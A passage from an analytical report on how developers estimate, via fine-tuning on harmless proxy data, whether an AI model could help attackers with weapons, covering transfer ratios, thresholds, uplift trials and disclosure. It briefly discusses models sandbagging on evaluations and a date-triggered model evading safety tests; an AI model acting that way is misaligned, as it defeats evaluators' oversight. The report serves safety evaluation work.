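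If an attacker cannot get the material, fine-tuning a model on proxy or hazardous data does not change the attacker's chance of producing a weapon. Both gains are zero and the transfer ratio is undefined, even if the hazardous data taught the model a great deal. A ratio based on answers to technical questions could still be calculated, but it would measure the model's knowledge, not the risk from that attacker. Better design information might, however, help a state that already has the material.

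Public tests with "nuclear" in their title or scope measure several other things.

- *Policy choices.* Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They tested what models recommend that governments do, which has no direct bearing on whether a model could help build a weapon.
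- *Obtaining and moving material.* The nuclear plans in Gupta and colleagues' study covered acquiring material and getting it across a border. Participants did not design or build a weapon on paper, and the study did not estimate casualties for this field. The absence of material uplift therefore applies to planning a smuggling operation.
- *Biology and chemistry under a wider heading.* *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses four automated question sets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. They are WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and two tests of laboratory biology. Good or bad scores on these are very weak evidence about nuclear weapons.

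An evaluator with only public evidence can reasonably claim that a model knows a certain amount of unclassified nuclear science, or that it did or did not help people write a better plan for a stated part of the problem. A model that failed basic nuclear physics would probably be little help with weapon design. Passing is much less informative, because the public test leaves out the rest of the knowledge that weapon design requires. Claims about design ability require a classified test, and claims about what hazardous training would add require a model trained on classified data.

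The case for leaving nuclear weapons out of a safety evaluation depends on obstacles outside the model staying in place. A developer who makes this case should state that dependence openly, and should not present a good score on public physics questions, or a refusal to discuss weapons, as evidence that the model is unable to help build them.

### Does hands-on skill make text tests overstate the danger?

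Evaluators agree that written tests don't measure hands-on skill, but they may disagree about what this implies. They could conclude that the tests overstate the danger, because people will fail in the lab even with good advice. They could also conclude that the tests leave an important part of the danger unmeasured, and that nobody should assume measuring it would be reassuring.

Hong and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for the first view. They conclude that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things text did not. Participants who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture.

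But some details of the same trial fit the second view better. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which was expected to be difficult because it depends on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Cell culture was also where the models appeared to help most. Their limits were clearest in DNA assembly, where they often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were errors of information, which better models or better training data could fix. The low completion rate is therefore not proof that hands-on skill will remain the obstacle.

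People with laboratory training might also misuse a model. They already have much of the practical skill and may lack only specialised information, so a written test could be a better guide to how much a model would help them than it was for Hong and colleagues' novices. Forty per cent of the novices in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, so they may have missed some of the available help.

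A simple model clarifies what the dispute means for proxy training. Suppose that a project succeeds only if the information is right, with probability i, and the person carries it out correctly, with probability e:

chance of success = i × e.

Suppose i is 0.4 at the baseline, 0.5 after proxy training and 0.7 after hazardous training, while e stays at 0.1. The chance of success is then 4, 5 and 7 per cent respectively. A written test would show gains of 10 points from proxy training and 30 from hazardous training, but the chance of success rises by only 1 and 3 points. The test greatly overstates the danger, but the transfer ratio is one third on both measures.

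Suppose the hazardous data also contains practical know-how, such as how to recognise a failing experiment early, and raises e from 0.1 to 0.15. The chance of success after hazardous training becomes 10.5 per cent, and the transfer ratio falls to 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The written test still gives a ratio of one third. It therefore makes harmless data look like a better substitute than it is, while also overstating the absolute level of danger.

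So both views can be right about the same test. Written tests probably did lead people to expect too much of novices using mid-2025 models. But that doesn't justify subtracting a standard amount from every text score, because hands-on skill varies between people and tasks, and a model may help with hands-on work too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separately measuring how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory studies.

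Evaluators could apply this to training proxies without using anything hazardous. They would choose a difficult but harmless laboratory technique, then train one copy of a model on neighbouring techniques and another on the technique itself. Novices would attempt the technique with help from one of those copies or from the untrained baseline. The results would give a transfer ratio for practical success, which evaluators could compare with the ratio from a written test.

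Such a trial would be expensive. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to compare two groups, and still couldn't detect a moderate effect on their main outcome. A trial of training data would have three groups and probably smaller differences between them, so it would need either many more participants or an easier technique that more people could complete. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, would also provide more information about the people who don't finish.

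## From a proxy result to a claim about attackers

Evaluators can measure how a model scores on a harmless test after harmless training. To decide on a release, the developer has to turn that score into a claim about what attackers could do with the model. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. This standard is demanding because even a good estimate would be too low about half the time.

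### What each step assumes

Each of the four steps that Redwood Research describes adds an assumption. The table shows these steps for an invented test of 100 harmless questions, on which the developer treats a score of 60 as dangerous. The model's baseline score, with no refusals, is 40, and it scores 46 after training on harmless data.

| Step | In the invented case | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
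| Choose a risk metric | Whether a novice could complete a dangerous task with the model's help | No other attacker or route to harm matters more |
| Build a proxy task | The 100 harmless questions | A model that scores below 60 could not give enough help |
| Elicit the model's abilities | Removing refusals and training on harmless data | No attacker could get more out of the same data |
| Extrapolate to the risk | From a score of 46 to an attacker with hazardous data | Hazardous data would not raise the score to 60 |

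For the risk metric, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But the easiest route can depend on the attacker's data, because a route that is hard for a model trained on textbooks may be easy for one trained on the right documents.

Even if evaluators are more skilled than the attacker, the data they train on in the elicitation step is usually less useful for the attack. The score of 46 is therefore not an upper limit, and the extrapolation has to allow for the difference in data.

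Elicitation also relies on the model not deliberately underperforming. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can devise ways to underperform, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on harder problems, as expected.

An inability claim depends on all four assumptions in the table. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim in a safety argument a probability instead of treating it as true. If the four assumptions were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 66 per cent. If one of them failed, the model might still be harmless, but the test would no longer show it.

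### The threshold example

Harmless training added 6 points. If the harmless test measures the dangerous ability perfectly, the expected gain from hazardous data is 6 points divided by the transfer ratio.

| Assumed transfer ratio | Predicted gain from hazardous data | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 70 |

Given the same test result, the model stays well below the danger threshold if the ratio is 0.8, but reaches it if the ratio is 0.3, and the inability claim then fails.

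The ratio at which the claim fails is

break-even ratio = (proxy-trained score − baseline score) / (danger threshold − baseline score),

which here is 6/20, or 0.3. Evaluators can calculate it without any hazardous data. They then have to argue only that the true ratio is higher than 0.3, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

Noise in the scores makes this harder. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, so a measured gain of 6 could easily reflect a true gain of 3 or 9. Giving both versions of the model the same questions reduces the error in the difference. If the true gain were 9, the break-even ratio would rise to 0.45. Dividing by a small ratio also magnifies errors, so at a ratio of 0.3, an error of 3 points in the measured gain becomes an error of 10 points in the predicted score.

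The ratio also has to be the one for the proxy that the evaluators used. Suppose they switch to much worse harmless data, which raises the score by only 1 point, to 41. If hazardous data would add 20 points, the ratio for this proxy is 0.05. Evaluators who borrowed a ratio of 0.8 from a better proxy would predict a score of 41.25 with hazardous data. They would conclude that the model was safer than before, when they had only trained it on worse data. A small gain from training on harmless data is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the data was good.

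### When the harmless test is not the target task

Evaluators also have to show that the harmless test tracks the dangerous task. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), most of the work in an inability argument is justifying the capability thresholds and the validity of the tests. Suppose that someone could also score the target task out of 100, and that its danger threshold was also 60.

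| Version of the model (invented numbers) | Harmless test | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free baseline | 40 | 30 |
| After proxy training | 46 | 34 |
| After hazardous training | 47.5 | 62 |

The transfer ratio is 0.8 on the harmless test and 4/32, or about 0.13, on the target task. Evaluators who knew the first ratio would correctly predict a harmless-test score of 47.5 and see a comfortable margin of 12.5 points. An attacker with hazardous data would still have a dangerous model, because it would have learned details from that data that the harmless test does not cover. A perfect estimate of the ratio on a test proxy can therefore still support a false claim about attackers.

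A proxy result can also overstate the danger. A model might score 60 on the harmless test and still be of little use to an attacker because the real task needs hands-on skill, as it did for many of the novices in the laboratory trial.

A threshold should mark the score at which a model would become useful to an attacker. Goemans and colleagues say the ideal way to set one is to have people at different skill levels attempt the test tasks. They warn that volunteers may not have an attacker's motivation or practical constraints. Expert judgement can help, as can tests of how well people predict a model's results under new conditions.

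A threshold based on human performance may also be wrong for a fine-tuned model. Someone who scores 60 on a laboratory test usually knows much that the test doesn't cover, whereas a model may reach 60 through narrow practice. But a model trained on hazardous documents could also know the critical details and still score below 60. The best check would be for a cleared laboratory to train models on hazardous data and score them on both the harmless test and a test much closer to the target task.

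### Ways to narrow the ratio

Evaluators can reduce their uncertainty about the ratio, or allow for it, in several ways.

| Method | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal on harmless fields | Two datasets and two trained copies of the model for each rehearsal | Whether the dangerous field behaves like the harmless ones |
| Control trained on unrelated data | One more training run | How much hazardous data would add |
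| Learning curve over data size | A few smaller training runs | What the proxy leaves out, however much of it there is |
| Small run on real material in a secure government facility | Cleared staff, secure computers and some risk of a leak | What a much larger hazardous dataset would add |
| Margin below the danger threshold | No experiment, but the developer may hold back safe models | Whether the margin is large enough |

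#### Rehearsals

In a rehearsal, evaluators calibrate on harmless data by treating one subfield as if it were hazardous. For example, one team could build a training proxy from plant science without any material on grafting, while another team collects the grafting material. They would then compare the gains from the two datasets on a test of grafting. The proxy team should have the same budget and follow the same rules as in the real test, so that the rehearsal includes the mistakes people make when they can't look at the target material.

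One rehearsal gives only one ratio, so evaluators need several rehearsals, each with a different subfield. Suppose nine rehearsals give ratios of 0.35 or higher. In the threshold example, a ratio of 0.35 predicts a score of about 57, just below the danger threshold. If the dangerous field were like a random draw from the same group, each of the ten fields would be equally likely to have the lowest ratio, so the dangerous field would have a one in ten chance of falling below the other nine.

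The real chance is probably higher, because developers sometimes filter dangerous subjects out of a model's original training data and evaluators deliberately leave the most useful details out of the proxy. Rehearsals can easily imitate the evaluators' omissions. Imitating the developers' filtering requires training a new model without the chosen subfield, which is practical only for fairly small models.

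Experiments on password-locked models raise the same worry, that artificial cases may differ from natural ones. Redwood Research thinks that a few diverse examples would do much to answer it, and that a well-motivated theory reduces the need for experimental evidence. The partial theory for training proxies is that the ratio depends on how much the model has already learned, so rehearsals should include both familiar and unfamiliar subfields. If the ratio were not higher in the familiar ones, evaluators would have good reason to distrust their estimate for the dangerous field.

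#### Controls and learning curves

Suppose that training on the proxy raises a model's score from 40 to 46, and training a control copy on unrelated material raises it from 40 to 44. Then only 2 of the 6 points gained from the proxy come from its subject matter, and hazardous training would presumably add the other 4 points too. If harmless content gives 0.3 of the gain from hazardous content, the predicted score after hazardous training is 44 + 2/0.3, or about 51, instead of the 60 predicted without the control (40 + 6/0.3).

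This makes the claim look safer, but the ratio now applies only to what the model learns from the content, and it may well be lower than the overall ratio. The claim would fail if this content-only ratio fell to 2/16, or about 0.13. The control still makes the estimate clearer, because it removes a part of the gain that is unrelated to how closely the proxy resembles the hazardous data.

To plot a learning curve, evaluators repeat the training with different amounts of proxy data. Runs on 10 and 30 per cent of the data would add about 40 per cent to the computation needed for the full run. If the score rises from 43 with 1,000 examples to 46 with 10,000, it might reach 49 with 100,000. The evaluators should then not treat 46 as the highest score possible with proxy data, since an attacker could collect more examples.

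A flat curve is harder to interpret because the model may have reached its limit, or the proxy data may have nothing more in it that helps, as happened with general text for the invented encyclopedia in the scaling experiments.

#### A small hazardous run

Measuring the gain from hazardous data directly requires training on it. A government facility could fine-tune one copy of the model on, say, 1,000 hazardous examples and another on 1,000 harmless ones. If the first copy's score rose from 40 to 52 and the second's from 40 to 42, the ratio of harmless to hazardous gain at that dataset size would be 2/12, or about 0.17.

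A large gain from a small sample is more informative than a small gain. It shows that an attacker would not need much material, whereas a small gain might only mean that the sample was too small or poorly chosen. The run would also check whether the rehearsals predict the right ratio.

#### Margins

A safety margin is useful when the ratio remains uncertain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must sort risks into tiers that include safety margins. Under the code, they should consider under-elicitation, among other factors, when setting the margins.

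A fixed number of points is a poor safety margin for fine-tuning tests. Suppose the developer requires every proxy-trained model to score 50 or lower, which is at least 10 points under the danger threshold. A model that rises from 45 to 50 would stay below the threshold after training on hazardous data if the transfer ratio (the gain from proxy data divided by the gain from hazardous data) is above 5/15, or 0.33. For a model that rises from 20 to 50, the ratio must be above 30/40, or 0.75. The same 10-point margin gives the second model much less protection, because a model that gained so much from harmless data might gain far more from hazardous data.

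It makes more sense to choose the lowest ratio that the evaluators consider plausible and calculate the limit from that:

highest acceptable score = baseline score + lowest plausible ratio × (danger threshold − baseline score).

With a baseline of 40 and a lowest plausible ratio of 0.2, the limit is 44, so the model that scored 46 would fail. The developer would have to find better evidence about the ratio, restrict access to the model, or accept that it can't make an inability claim.

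The control and the learning curve take little enough work to include in nearly every serious fine-tuning test. Rehearsals take more work and are most worthwhile when the break-even ratio is inside the plausible range. If that ratio were 0.02, hardly any realistic rehearsal result would change the decision.

### Do developers train models better than attackers could?

Developers often argue that their tests are conservative because they can train a model better than an attacker can. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably be larger and more skilled than the whole group of lone-wolf terrorists it represents. When the open-source community publishes a better method, the red team can use it too.

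This advantage can compensate for a poor proxy. Suppose that the developer gets 1.5 times as much improvement from any dataset as the attacker would. At a transfer ratio of 0.3, hazardous data would add 20 points to the developer's model but only 13.3 to the attacker's. The attacker's model would then score about 53, and the inability claim would still hold. At a ratio of 0.2, the attacker's model would still reach 60.

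Developers could measure this advantage instead of assuming it. An outside team with the budget and experience of a plausible attacker could fine-tune the same model on the same harmless data. If the developer gained 6 points and the outside team gained 4, the developer's advantage would be a factor of 1.5. The advantage might be smaller with hazardous data. Good engineering helps a model learn more from hard practice problems, but teaching it a fact that a document states plainly may take little skill.

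The comparison also depends on who the attacker is. A national government may have far more people and better data than the evaluator. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities, which could make a state's fine-tuning more effective than the evaluator's. They suggest conservative thresholds as a partial answer. Such thresholds work only if the safety margin is large enough, and evaluators who have never seen the database have little basis for choosing that margin. It may be more honest to exclude such attackers from the claim, though the developer should then explain why that is reasonable.

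### Time and later methods

Attackers can keep working on an open-weight model long after its release. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so attackers can afford failed attempts. They can also combine fine-tuning with other changes, such as merging several models, which evaluators rarely test.

Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't do the work of the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting capability improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety argument for an open model may need more foresight, because the developer can't recall the model after a bad result.

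Evaluators could give their claims an expiry date. Suppose better elicitation methods add 3 points a year to the score attackers can reach. A predicted score of 47.5 would then rise to 60 in about four years, and a predicted score of 55, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.4, would get there in less than two. Progress won't be this regular, but the estimate would at least show whether the developer expects the claim to hold for months or years.

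One reply is that methods developed after a model's release may not matter much, since attackers will probably have better open models by then. This is an argument that the release adds little risk, not an inability argument, and it depends on other developers releasing comparable models. A developer who relies on it should say so and still consider what the older model could do without those releases.

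### Training close to the test

Training on material close to the test can raise a score without making the model more dangerous. Redwood Research gives an extreme example in which a developer trains a model to evade safety testing whenever it sees the date 2024. Even a very weak model could learn to do this, so success would be weak evidence that the model could have done it without the training.

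Inflated scores are normally the safer error for an inability claim, as with ProtocolQA in the gpt-oss tests. But practice with the test format can make the estimated ratio of proxy gain to hazardous gain too high, which leads evaluators to underestimate the hazardous gain. Suppose that in a rehearsal, proxy training adds 3 points from real learning and 3 from format practice, while training on the held-out subfield adds 10 points from real learning. The measured ratio is 0.6, although the ratio for real learning is 0.3. If evaluators apply 0.6 to a real test where the proxy added 3 points and gave no format practice, they will predict a hazardous gain of 5 points instead of 10.

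Evaluators can avoid this by making the training data equally similar to the test in the rehearsal and the real run. They should also use questions separate from the test to decide when to stop training. In OpenAI's cyber experiment, Wallace and colleagues used the public benchmark Cybench for this.

Moving the training data further from the test also has a drawback. Redwood Research warns that a model could then perform honestly in training and sandbag only on the test. In its example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model fails a test task, the developer can't be sure that it lacks the ability, because it might have been sandbagging on that task alone. Reporting results on both a close test and a distant one would help readers judge the two problems. A high score on the close test and a low one on the distant test would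 suggest narrow practice, though it would not rule out sandbagging.

### What evaluators should disclose

Others can check an inability claim only if they know the assumptions behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers report about elicitation with the EU code, which calls for methods that match the capabilities of potential attackers. The code lists fine-tuning as one example of such methods but does not specify what data evaluators should use.

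Besides describing the training data and giving the gain from each source, evaluators should disclose:

- The attacker they have in mind, including that attacker's computing budget, expertise and access to data. METR asked OpenAI for these assumptions during its review of the gpt-oss tests.
- The baseline score, the proxy-trained score and the danger threshold, with margins of error. Anyone can calculate the break-even ratio from these numbers.
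- The lowest transfer ratio they consider plausible, with the evidence for it, including any rehearsals that gave a worse result.
- How close the training data was to the test, and what happened to the control copy.
- Which attackers and kinds of data the claim excludes, and when they expect to repeat the test.

The danger threshold is the item developers are most likely to withhold, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Without it, readers can't tell whether the developer moved the threshold after seeing the score. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. Because new tests make this difficult, it suggests that developers instead update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. The choice of test needs similar protection because, as Goemans and colleagues note, commercial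 pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which a model does badly.

Disclosure could also help attackers. A detailed account of which documents improved a model most would show them what to collect. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefit of transparency justified sharing only high-level details of their training. Scores, thresholds and ratios seem similarly safe to publish, and evaluators can group sensitive sources into broad categories.

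Independent reviewers can examine the rest in private. For gpt-oss, METR received a detailed description of the training data and records of test runs on an earlier fine-tuned model. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving independent reviewers a report on the elicitation process along with transcripts of individual runs. Under the EU code, developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited a model's abilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. With private review, the public still has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should be free to say which assumptions it could not confirm.

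A developer could then state the claim in the invented case precisely: "An attacker with up to $1 million for computing and no access to classified data could not raise this model's score to 60 within the next year, assuming that our harmless data gives more than 30 per cent of the gain from hazardous data." Someone who thought the true figure was 20 per cent could reject the claim without disputing any of the developer's measurements.
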